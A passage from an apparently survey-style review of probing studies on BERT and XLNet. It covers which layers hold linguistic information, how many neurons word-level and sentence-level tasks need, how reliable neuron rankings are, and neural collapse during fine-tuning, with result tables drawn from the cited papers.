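Liu and colleagues, like Dalvi and colleagues, suspect that scores fall again toward the top because the upper layers specialize in the pre-training task. They also suggest that a vector of fixed size can make room for this specialization only by losing general information. To test this, they measured how well each layer in three versions of ELMo, an earlier language model, could predict the neighboring words, which is what ELMo was trained to do. The layers that did this best scored worst on the linguistic probes. Liu and colleagues didn't run this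 test on BERT.

A peak in the middle layers may therefore show where BERT finishes computing a word's grammatical role, or only the point after which other information begins to displace information about that role. Liu and colleagues are similarly cautious about semantic information in the upper layers. They think it more likely that some is there because it happens to help with pre-training than because those layers exist to encode it.

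*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), which examines monolingual and multilingual BERT models, finds that part-of-speech information is more spread out across the layers than the highest-scoring layer suggests.

### Surface, syntax and meaning in the [CLS] vector

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, asked a similar question about whole sentences. They probed the [CLS] vector at layers 1 to 12 of frozen BERT-base with ten tasks that each assign one label to a sentence. They concluded that surface features are in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top, which became a common summary of BERT.

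The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column applies a 99% rule to their scores, with the best single layer as the reference.

| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Best layer | First layer within 1% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 94.2 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Word content | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 | 63.5 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 4 | 4 |
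| Depth of parse tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Main phrases in order | Syntactic | 63.6 | 71.3 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Swapped words | Syntactic | 50.3 | 74.4 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 9 | 9 |
| Verb tense | Semantic | 82.2 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Number of subject | Semantic | 77.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 84.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Number of object | Semantic | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 78.7 | 7 | 4 |
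| Replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 12 | 12 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 53.9 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 9 | 9 |

The surface tasks clearly peak early, but the difference between syntax and semantics is much weaker. The best layer averages 7.3 for syntactic tasks and 8.6 for semantic ones, and the two groups overlap. Subject number (singular or plural), a semantic task, peaks at layer 6, three layers before the syntactic task of detecting swapped words. Verb tense, also semantic, comes within 1% of its best score at layer 5, earlier than any of the three syntactic tasks. Classifying tense and number as semantic is also debatable, since English often marks them with a word ending.

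Jawahar and colleagues repeated the tests on an untrained BERT with random weights, because even random networks preserve a good deal of their input. Subtracting the untrained model's scores changes which layer looks best for some tasks. For identifying a sentence's main phrases, the trained model's advantage is largest at layers 9 and 10, although its raw score peaks at layer 7. For telling whether the object is singular or plural, the advantage is largest at layer 1, where the untrained model does little better than guessing. For sentence length, the untrained model reaches about 91% at layer 12 and the trained one only 69.5%, so the low best layer on this task reflects what training removes from the upper layers.

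The late peak for swapped words probably has a different cause. All these scores come from [CLS], and Mohebbi and colleagues found that they could detect swapped words several layers earlier from the average of the other vectors. For that task, the table is a better guide to when the evidence reaches [CLS] than to when it first appears in BERT.

Jawahar and colleagues ran two further experiments on the word vectors. In one, they represented 3,000 phrases and 500 spans that weren't phrases by the vectors of their first and last words, and an algorithm sorted them into ten clusters without seeing any labels. The clusters matched the phrase types best at layer 1, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the score fell to 0.16 at layer 8. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers dilute phrase information. Yet Dalvi and colleagues' trained chunking probes did far better at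 layer 8 than at layer 1. Clustering, like CKA, mostly reflects the largest differences between vectors, whereas a trained probe doesn't depend on those. So phrase types stand out most in the lowest layers, but a probe trained on labeled examples predicts them best in the middle layers.

The other experiment is the clearest evidence that distance affects depth. A classifier read BERT's vector at a hidden verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular noun "cabinet" comes between the plural subject and its verb and could mislead the classifier. Without such a noun, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and came within 1% of its best at layer 5. With one, accuracy was 40.4% at layer 1 and didn't come within 1% of its best until layer 8. With four, accuracy peaked at only 48.9%, at layer 9. The classifier used the same kind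 of input and label throughout, so this comparison avoids the differences between tasks that complicate the others. It suggests that how much context a particular sentence requires matters more than whether a task is "syntactic" or "semantic".

### Where the top-ranked neurons come from

In all the single-layer tests, a tenth of a point can decide which layer is best when several score nearly the same. Durrani and colleagues instead trained one probe on all layers joined together, ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, and counted how many of the top-ranked ones came from each layer. They argue that this compares the layers on equal terms and distinguishes them more clearly. For POS tagging in the Transformer version of ELMo, layers 1, 2 and 3 score almost the same individually, but most of the top neurons come from layer 1.

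BERT's top neurons come from every layer on all four word-level tasks, but in different proportions. Layers 4 to 7 contribute most for SEM tagging, the middle and higher layers for chunking, and the final layers for CCG tagging, well above the layers where CCG accuracy peaks. XLNet's top neurons are more concentrated. Its POS neurons come mainly from the lower layers, though hardly any come from the embedding layer, and layer 1 contributes the largest share for SEM tagging.

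The neurons for different labels within a task can also come from different layers. In BERT, the neurons for adjectives come mostly from the embedding layer, which has no context, while those for foreign words come from the end of the network. A single layer number for "part of speech" averages over these differences.

Durrani and colleagues take the spread in BERT to mean that every layer has neurons specialized for particular linguistic properties. Repetition of the same information across layers could produce the same pattern. If a neuron in layer 3 and another in layer 9 always have identical values, the probe makes the same predictions whether it gives one of them a weight of 1 or each a weight of 0.5. The λ₁ penalty is equal in both cases, but the λ₂ penalty, which squares the weights, is half as large when the weight is split. Training therefore favors splitting it, and both layers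 appear among the sources although either neuron alone would be enough.

Repetition likely explains much of the POS tagging result, since so many layers can do that task alone. It doesn't explain the contrast with XLNet, however. Durrani and colleagues used the same two penalties for both models on POS, SEM and CCG tagging, so the probe's settings didn't cause the difference there. One plausible reason is that XLNet's upper layers are less useful for these tasks, as the drop in its word-level scores at layer 12 suggests.

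A probe for a word-level task needs only BERT's lower layers, but some of the task's top-ranked neurons are in higher layers.

### How strict is the order?

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reexamined the work of Tenney, Jawahar and their colleagues. They argued that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation of surface, syntactic and semantic knowledge was inconclusive, and that layer depth may be the wrong way to explain how BERT works. The overlaps in the table above support them. If verb tense can be read from an earlier layer than parse tree depth, and the ranking of tasks depends on the measure, there are no separate stages for syntax and meaning.

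The layers can still follow a loose order without forming separate stages. Tenney and colleagues reported that individual decisions often depart from the pipeline. *Derivational Probing* (2025) provides newer evidence for a loose order, and it avoids comparing tasks with different labels and scoring by applying the expected-layer formula to parts of the same parse tree. Its probe transforms BERT's word vectors so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree, and the score is the share of links that the probe recovers. The data are 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The concert caused a major stir".

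In all four sentence patterns tested, links inside small phrases ("a major stir") had a lower expected layer than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This held for both sizes of BERT, with results averaged over five random seeds, so the order is unlikely to be an accident of one training run of the probe. But in GPT-2, which uses only the words to the left as context, the two kinds of links had nearly the same expected layer. Building small phrases first may therefore be particular to BERT and not necessary for every language model.

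*Derivational Probing* also links this timing to mistakes. When BERT-base preferred an ungrammatical verb form, it tended to connect the subject and verb too early, whereas BERT-large tended to connect them too late. The evidence is weak, since the models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 cases.

The loose order is enough for Dalvi and colleagues' layer result, which requires only that word-level labels be readable in the early layers. It does not support the stronger idea that BERT has one layer for grammar and another for meaning.

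### What the wider literature finds

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntactic knowledge in Transformer language models. Of these, 56 used probes and reported where in the model syntactic information was strongest, most often the middle layers. The studies typically described the encoding there as "stronger, rather than exclusive". Graichen and colleagues, citing Niu and colleagues, favor the view that information builds up gradually in overlapping stages.

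This count concerns the best layer, so the first sufficient layer could still be near the bottom. It is also imprecise, because studies draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places. It covers only syntax, so it doesn't show where the information for judging sentiment or entailment is strongest.

The agreement is less broad than the number of studies suggests, because much of the work examines the same model. BERT accounts for 30% of the more than 3,000 results in the whole review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The review doesn't give these shares separately for the 56 studies of layers. Of all the articles, 69% test only English, and only 13% compare models that read in both directions, as BERT does, with models that read from left to right, as most current chatbots do.

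## How many neurons does each kind of task need?

For each task, Dalvi and colleagues found a minimal set of BERT's 9,984 neurons with which a probe performs almost as well as it does with all of them. Word-level tasks needed 425 neurons on average and sentence-level tasks needed 130. Marking the phrases in a sentence needed 750, and detecting whether two Quora questions mean the same thing needed only ten.

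### Ranking the neurons

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) introduced the ranking method in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a study of translation and language models built on LSTMs. The method relies on the linear probe described earlier and on the two penalties used to train the probe.

The first penalty (L1) pulls every weight toward zero with the same strength, λ₁, so a neuron that hardly helps the probe ends up with a weight of zero. The second (L2) pulls a weight w toward zero with strength 2λ₂|w|. This pull weakens as the weight shrinks, so it reduces large weights without removing small ones.

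Penalties that are too strong greatly reduce the probe's accuracy. In a test on English POS tagging, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 94.0% without penalties to 93.4% with λ₁ at 0.00001, 82.8% at 0.001 and 14.3% at 0.1. They chose 0.00001 for both penalties, and Dalvi and colleagues used the same values for every task in BERT and XLNet.

Durrani and colleagues found choosing the penalties by hand error-prone and automated it. For each pair of values they computed

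S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_free − A_pen)

where A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of neurons switched on, A_free is the accuracy without penalties, and A_pen is the accuracy with them. A high score means that the ranking separates useful neurons from useless ones at little cost in accuracy. The search led to very different penalties for different tasks. For BERT, λ₁ is 100 times larger for POS tagging than for CCG tagging, and λ₂ is 10,000 times larger.

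To see how the trained weights become a ranking, suppose there are two labels and four neurons, with these absolute weights:

| Label | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Verb | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

For each label, the algorithm sorts the neurons by absolute weight, because a strongly negative weight affects the prediction as much as a strongly positive one. It then picks the top neurons that together hold a given share of the label's total weight, and combines the picks for all labels. At a share of 50%, it picks A for the noun label and D for the verb label. At 80%, it adds B for the noun label and C for the verb label. The algorithm starts from a very small share and raises it step by step, ranking neurons higher the earlier they enter, so A and D rank above B and C.

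In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) describe a flaw in this procedure. It gives every label about the same number of places in the ranking, however many neurons the label needs. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, each label gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. They instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across all labels, which worked better in early tests and suits large label sets.

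The flaw should matter more for word-level tasks, which have 22 to 1,272 labels, than for tasks with only two. With two labels, a prediction depends on the difference between their weights, so training tends to make the two sets of weights equal in size and opposite in sign. Both labels then end up with nearly the same selected neurons.

### From a ranking to a minimal set

The researchers then train a new probe from scratch on only the top N neurons, and repeat this with a larger N until the probe's score is close enough to the oracle's. Dalvi and colleagues required 97% of the oracle's score. Durrani and colleagues increased N by 1% of the model's neurons at a time and used two other limits, stricter or looser than 97%, which are discussed below.

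Retraining the probe changes the result a lot. Durrani and colleagues also tested the original probe without retraining, keeping 20% of BERT's neurons (about 2,000) and setting the rest to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| SEM | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Chunking | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
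| CCG | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |

The top 2,000 neurons give 90.2% on POS tagging without retraining the probe, while the top 400 give 95.9% with retraining. A new probe can adjust its weights to compensate for the missing neurons, so a minimal set measures how much information its neurons contain, not how heavily the first probe relied on them.

A smaller probe is also less able to memorize. With 400 neurons instead of 9,984, the selectivity of the POS probe rises from 14.5 to 31.7 points, and its accuracy on random labels falls from about 82% to 64%. For CCG tagging, selectivity is only 15.1 points even with 1,500 selected neurons. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that a random set of neurons might also do reasonably well on CCG. The table is consistent with this: the top fifth beats a random fifth by only four points. The weak penalties they used for CCG may contribute, because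 weak penalties do less to concentrate the weight on a few neurons.

### The counts for the eleven tasks

These are the minimal sets that Dalvi and colleagues found, with scores in percent. The oracle's scores differ slightly from those in the layer experiment because the probes come from separate runs.

| Task | BERT: neurons | BERT: oracle | BERT: minimal set | XLNet: neurons | XLNet: oracle | XLNet: minimal set |
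|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 290 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 280 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| SEM | 330 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 290 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| CCG | 330 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 690 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Chunking | 750 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 660 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| SST-2 | 30 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 70 | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| MRPC | 190 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 170 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
| MNLI | 30 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 90 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| QNLI | 40 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 20 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
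| QQP | 10 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 20 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| RTE | 320 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 400 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| STS-B | 290 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 300 | 88.9 | 86.6 |

XLNet shows the same contrast as BERT, with averages of 480 neurons for word-level tasks and 153 for sentence-level tasks. The largest set, 750 neurons for chunking in BERT, is less than 8% of the model's neurons. The paper therefore claims that any one task can do without at least 92% of the neurons.

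But the two groups overlap. In BERT, RTE needs 320 neurons and STS-B 290, about as many as POS tagging (290), SEM tagging (330) and CCG tagging (330). MRPC needs 190. The other four sentence-level tasks need far fewer, averaging 28 neurons in BERT and 50 in XLNet. Those four tasks have at least 67,000 training examples each, while the other three have fewer than 6,000 each, so fine-tuning may partly explain the low counts.

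RTE's count is the least reliable. RTE has only 277 test pairs, so the 3% tolerance amounts to about six answers, and a few lucky or unlucky predictions could change the count a lot. STS-B is a more reliable exception because it has 1,500 test pairs and its count is nearly the same in both models.

The sets also differ in how much accuracy they lose. BERT's chunking set scores 0.6 points below the oracle, and its SST-2 set 2.2 points below. If both lost the same amount, chunking would probably need fewer than 750 neurons and SST-2 more than 30, which would narrow the gap between them.

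### How the count moves with the threshold

Durrani and colleagues counted neurons for the same four word-level tasks using tolerances of about 2 points and 0.5 points. Their counts appear here next to those from the 97% rule.

| Task | BERT: 97% rule | BERT: 2 points | BERT: 0.5 points | XLNet: 97% rule | XLNet: 2 points | XLNet: 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 290 | 250 | 400 | 280 | 250 | 400 |
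| SEM | 330 | 250 | 400 | 290 | 400 | 400 |
| Chunking | 750 | 600 | 1,000 | 660 | 600 | 1,000 |
| CCG | 330 | 698 | 1,500 | 690 | 734 | 1,500 |

POS tagging needs a fairly stable number of neurons, from 250 to 400, while CCG tagging needs from 330 to 1,500 in the same model. Part of the variation for CCG comes from different target scores. Durrani and colleagues trained their CCG probe on several times as much text, and their oracle reached 92.2%, compared with 89.9% for Dalvi and colleagues. The set of 330 neurons therefore has to reach a much lower score than the set of 698, which gets 91.7%.

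The figure of 1,500 is also less firm than it looks. On the test data, the 698 neurons already come within 0.43 points of the oracle, so they would pass the stricter limit as well. More than doubling the set gains only 0.6 points. When accuracy rises this slowly, a small change in the limit or in the data can move the count by hundreds of neurons. (One of the XLNet entries for SEM tagging must be wrong, because the same 400 neurons have an accuracy of 92.6% at one limit and 90.9% at the other.)

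The lowest sentence-level counts would hold even under a stricter limit of 0.5 points. BERT's 30 neurons for MNLI score slightly above the oracle, and its ten for QQP score 0.4 points below it. Tightening the limit would raise the counts for SST-2 and QNLI, but also those for the word-level tasks.

A larger model doesn't necessarily need more neurons for a task. The original ELMo has 3,072 neurons and its Transformer version has 7,168, yet at the stricter limit they needed 368 and 430 for POS tagging, close to the 400 that BERT and XLNet needed. The number of neurons is therefore a more useful measure for POS tagging than the percentage, which is 12% in ELMo and 4% in BERT. The Transformer version of ELMo is an exception on other tasks, needing 716 neurons for SEM tagging and 2,365 for CCG tagging.

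### One sufficient set among many

A minimal set of 290 neurons is enough for POS tagging, but the task may not require those particular neurons. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose just ten neurons out of 9,984, and finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

Dalvi and colleagues found a second set of neurons for each task. Starting from the joined lower layers used by their more efficient classifier, they removed neurons that correlated with others and ranked the rest. For POS tagging in BERT, this gave 300 neurons from layers 0 to 2 alone. These reached 93.9% accuracy, nearly matching the 94.3% of the 290 neurons chosen from all 13 layers.

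| Task | BERT: whole model | BERT: reduced model | XLNet: whole model | XLNet: reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 290 | 300 | 280 | 300 |
| SEM | 330 | 400 | 290 | 400 |
| CCG | 330 | 400 | 690 | 300 |
| Chunking | 750 | 600 | 660 | 600 |
| SST-2 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| MRPC | 190 | 100 | 170 | 100 |
| MNLI | 30 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| QNLI | 40 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| QQP | 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
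| RTE | 320 | 30 | 400 | 100 |
| STS-B | 290 | 400 | 300 | 400 |

The group averages change less than the counts for some individual tasks. BERT's word-level average is 425 neurons both times, and its sentence-level average falls from 130 to 89. Individual tasks can change about tenfold. QNLI in XLNet rises from 20 neurons to 200, and RTE in BERT falls from 320 to 30, though its accuracy also drops to 65.7%. The difference between word-level and sentence-level tasks is therefore more reliable than the count for any one task.

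### What the 85% figure means

The 85% figure comes from the test of general redundancy. Dalvi and colleagues grouped correlated neurons and kept one from each group, without using any task labels. Their clustering method starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, until no two groups are closer than a chosen threshold. They then trained a new probe on the remaining neurons for each task.

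A threshold of 0.7 removes 85% of BERT's neurons, leaving 1,488 on average. The average score over the eleven tasks is 88.2%, practically the same as the 88.3% with all neurons. The word-level tasks improve slightly on average, probably because the smaller probes overfit less. CCG accuracy, for example, rises from 89.8% to 91.6%.

Distance here is one minus the absolute correlation, so a threshold of 0.7 allows groups to merge when their neurons have an average absolute correlation of only 0.3. At that level, one neuron's value accounts for 9% of the variation in the other's, so most of the removed neurons need not be near-copies of those that remain. The result shows that a probe can work with 15% of the neurons if they are varied enough. At a threshold of 0.3, which requires an average absolute correlation of at least 0.7, the reduction is 51%. It is 74% for the vectors used in word-level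 tasks and 37% for those used in sentence-level tasks.

Dalvi and colleagues report a 92% reduction in neurons for XLNet and conclude that it is more redundant than BERT. That figure is based on an average of 830 remaining neurons across only the four word-level tasks, although the accuracy next to it is averaged over all eleven tasks. BERT keeps 792 neurons for the word-level tasks, also a 92% reduction, so the two models are practically equal on this measure. Across all eleven tasks, XLNet keeps about 1,514 neurons, an 85% reduction.

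### Interchangeable and specific neurons

Higher thresholds affect the two kinds of task very differently. This table lists the number of neurons left in BERT and the resulting score in percent.

| Task | All neurons | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 95.7 | 792: 96.2 | 764: 96.1 | 443: 95.6 |
| SEM | 92.0 | 789: 93.2 | 758: 93.2 | 378: 91.8 |
| CCG | 89.8 | 792: 91.6 | 762: 91.3 | 429: 89.9 |
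| Chunking | 94.5 | 795: 94.1 | 748: 94.0 | 357: 91.0 |
| SST-2 | 90.5 | 1,404: 89.8 | 982: 89.2 | 778: 56.5 |
| MRPC | 85.8 | 2,258: 86.3 | 1,367: 85.0 | 812: 70.3 |
| MNLI | 81.7 | 2,025: 81.7 | 1,239: 80.6 | 798: 53.2 |
| QNLI | 90.3 | 1,867: 89.3 | 1,191: 88.3 | 797: 80.0 |
| QQP | 91.2 | 1,907: 91.1 | 1,226: 90.0 | 814: 77.6 |
| RTE | 70.0 | 2,315: 69.0 | 1,531: 62.8 | 854: 59.2 |
| STS-B | 89.5 | 1,419: 87.8 | 982: 82.6 | 785: 32.5 |

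At a threshold of 0.9, the word-level tasks have about 400 neurons left and still perform well. POS accuracy is 95.6%, higher than with the 290 top-ranked neurons. The sentence-level tasks have about 800 neurons left, but accuracy on most of them drops sharply. SST-2 falls to 56.5%, even though 30 well-chosen neurons are enough for it, and MRPC falls to 70.3%. These scores are not far above the 50.9% and 68.4% from always giving the same answer.

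For word-level tasks, the neurons seem largely interchangeable. Each contributes a little, and a few hundred varied ones work about as well as the top-ranked ones. Sentence-level tasks depend on having the right neurons. In a model fine-tuned to separate good reviews from bad ones, many neurons' activations probably rise and fall with the answer, so those neurons would correlate with each other and form a few large groups. At a threshold of 0.9, the groups are so loose that they also include neurons with little connection to the answer, and a random pick can easily be one of those.

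At a threshold of 0.7, randomly picked representative neurons still score within two points of the full set on every sentence-level task, so more than one set of neurons must contain the information each task needs.

The result at 0.9 also depends on chance. If only a few groups of neurons matter, the choice of neuron to represent each group matters too, which may be why QNLI keeps 80.0% while MNLI drops to 53.2%. Fine-tuning could also explain the contrast between word-level and sentence-level tasks, since only the sentence-level models were fine-tuned.

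### Can the ranking be trusted?

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* that ranking neurons by their weights is sensitive to correlated neurons, to how much each neuron varies, and to the penalties. If several neurons carry the same information, they can split the weight and all end up low in the ranking. A neuron whose values are ten times as large as another's needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect.

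They proposed choosing neurons by how well a probe performs with them. A greedy search starts with the neuron that best predicts the labels of held-out words, then repeatedly adds the neuron that improves the predictions most. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 out of 768 neurons would mean training about 38,400 probes. To avoid this, they modeled the vectors for each label as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. The distribution for any subset of neurons follows directly from the full one, so they had to train the probe only once. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also selects neurons by performance, and describes retraining for every combination as infeasible.

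In the last layer of multilingual BERT, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough for a grammatical attribute such as tense or number, on average across 36 languages. Two neurons could largely separate the English past tense from the present. These attributes also belong to individual words, so a property of words doesn't always take hundreds of neurons. But an attribute has far fewer values than POS tagging has tags, and 35 is the point where adding neurons brings diminishing returns, not the number needed to reach 97% of an oracle's performance. The method also assumes that neuron values follow a Gaussian distribution, so it can miss informative neurons whose values don't.

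Antverg and Belinkov compared both kinds of ranking with a simpler one that uses no probe and ranks neurons by how much their average values differ between labels. They tested all three on multilingual BERT, across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and tried each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They also tested random rankings and reversed ones, which put the lowest-ranked neurons first.

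In almost half of the combinations, the top neurons always beat random ones, and random ones always beat the bottom neurons. In the rest, one probe with a random or even reversed ranking could beat the other with its best ranking, so the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. High accuracy from a set of neurons is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is good. Still, for any given probe, better-ranked neurons generally did better, so the rankings are informative.

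The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets, up to the tested maximum of 150. If this carries over to the GLUE tasks, a different ranking might further reduce the sentence-level counts but would have less effect on the word-level counts, which could widen the gap between them.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons that a probe finds informative. They changed the values of selected neurons at one layer and let the later layers predict the word. Setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero usually had no effect on the prediction. Shifting values from one label's average toward another's was much more effective at changing it. In Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 gave the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases, while setting the same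 neurons to zero never did.

The probe-free ranking was usually the most effective for these changes, although it did less well when tested with probes. For singular and plural in Spanish, changing 80 neurons from this ranking in layer 12 produced the intended kind of error in 40% of cases, while changing 150 neurons from the ranking by probe weights produced it in 23%. The neurons most useful to a probe are therefore not always the ones that matter most to the model, and a minimal set counts only those useful to the probe. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses the probe-free ranking to avoid the limitations of probes.

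In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared neurons chosen by ranking with neurons chosen at random, using a separate probe for each part of speech on individual layers of BERT. The numbers are average accuracies in percent.

| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 70 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, L2 penalty only | 95 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
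| Probe weights, L1 penalty only | 93 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Random | 81 | 86 | 89 | 92 |

The advantage of the L2 ranking over random neurons shrinks from 14 points with 30 neurons to 6 with 100. Fan and colleagues attribute the good scores of random neurons to the probe's ability to memorize. Random neurons would also score well if many neurons were interchangeable, and the clustering results suggest that this is part of the explanation. The paper finds that different methods agree only partly on which neurons are best. The overlap between the elastic-net ranking and the others averaged 0.26, equivalent to two lists of 50 neurons sharing about 20, compared with 0.02 for random lists.

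*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) tests chunking in RoBERTa, which has the same number of layers and neurons as BERT-base. Probes retrained on 20 to 30% of the neurons did as well as a probe on all of them, and it made very little difference whether those neurons came from the top of the ranking, the bottom or a random selection. Without retraining, by contrast, the top fifth of BERT's neurons beat the bottom fifth by 22 points on chunking. But 20 to 30% is 2,000 to 3,000 neurons, several times the minimal set of 750, so the ranking could still matter for smaller sets.

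Arps and colleagues also trained chunking probes on text in which they had replaced a third of the words with others that fit the same grammatical context. Only about 25% of the top 1,000 neurons were the same as for the original text, compared with 10% expected by chance. They suggest that the probes trained on the altered text relied more on syntax and less on meaning. The overlap could also be low because many neurons are interchangeable, so a small change in the data can change their ranking. Their comparison doesn't include two probes trained on the same text, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

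## Why do sentence tasks need so few neurons?

Dalvi and colleagues suggest that in sentence-level tasks the network learns to "filter and mold" its features into a few high-level ones. They add that neurons in deeper layers are richer and better tuned to the task, so a few are enough. But they used fine-tuned models only for the sentence-level tasks, and fine-tuning alone could produce low neuron counts. It trains the model to put a single answer into a single vector, and perhaps any task would need only a few neurons after such training.

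The two explanations overlap, since a network learns to filter features for a task only if it is trained on that task. But if the filtering comes from depth, the top layers of a frozen BERT should already have a few strong sentence-level neurons. If it comes from fine-tuning, they shouldn't, and a word-level task should need far fewer neurons in a BERT fine-tuned on that task. The available experiments favor fine-tuning, although none covers all the cases.

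### Two classes need only one direction

For a task with K classes, fine-tuning adds an output layer that computes a score for each class,

s(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

where h is the sentence vector, w(k) holds one weight per neuron and b(k) is a constant. The model turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing. K classes have K − 1 independent differences, and each depends on h along a single direction, such as w(1) − w(2). Moving h in any direction at right angles to all of these has no effect on the prediction.

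With two classes, only one direction matters, u = w(1) − w(2). Training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to h is −(1 − p)u for a sentence in class 1 and (1 − p)u for a sentence in class 2. Every example therefore pushes h one way or the other along the same line, and pushes harder the more wrong the model is. The output layer starts with random weights, so u involves nearly every neuron, and the push moves many of them at once. (As Mosbach and colleagues describe, BERT's default setup has one more small layer between the [CLS] vector and the output layer, so the argument is only approximate for [CLS] itself.)

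Many neurons then end up with a noisy copy of the same answer. Suppose that each neuron's average value differs between the two classes by one standard deviation, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that it is independent from neuron to neuron. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies 69% of sentences correctly. Averaging n such neurons leaves the gap unchanged but divides the noise by √n, so the accuracy is

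accuracy = Φ(√n · d / 2)

where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 1, four neurons give 84%, ten give 94% and thirty give 99.7%. No single neuron needs to be good for a few tens of them to be nearly perfect.

Shared noise limits this gain. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.3, ten neurons reach only 79% accuracy, and adding more can't raise it above 82%. So a few neurons are enough only if their noise is fairly independent or individual neurons separate the classes well.

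Dalvi and colleagues' clustering results don't rule out the idea of copies, because noisy copies needn't be strongly correlated. At a threshold of 0.3, clustering removed only half as large a share of neurons for sentence-level tasks as for word-level ones, so the neurons in fine-tuned [CLS] vectors were less correlated. In the example with d = 1, two neurons have a correlation of only 0.2, because most of their variation is noise. Even with d = 3, the correlation is 0.69, just below the average of 0.7 that this threshold requires.

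### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described an extreme form of this concentration in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three kinds of network on seven standard datasets and continued training after the networks stopped making errors on the training data. The last-layer vectors of examples with the same label converged toward their class average. The class averages became equally distant from each other, the output weights lined up with them, and the network came to assign each example to the class with the nearest average.

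K equally distant points span K − 1 dimensions, which is also the number of directions that the output layer can use. Two classes end up at the ends of a line, and three at the corners of a triangle. After complete collapse, any neuron whose average differs between two classes could separate their training examples perfectly on its own.

Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT appears to stop well short of this collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the variation within classes while BERT-base trained on MultiNLI, the dataset behind MNLI, and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps, over three runs on each dataset.

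Partial concentration is still possible, since collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that signs of collapse begin to appear before the training error reaches zero. A task can need few neurons as long as the gap between classes is large compared with the noise in some neurons, even if the vectors still vary a lot in other ways.

That other variation can also be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained an image classifier on ten classes merged in pairs into five labels. The classifier's vectors seemed to collapse into five groups, but a clustering algorithm could still recover the original ten classes from them. Similarly, a fine-tuned language model may put its answer in a few neurons and still keep some of the other information it represents.

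### The same vector before and after fine-tuning

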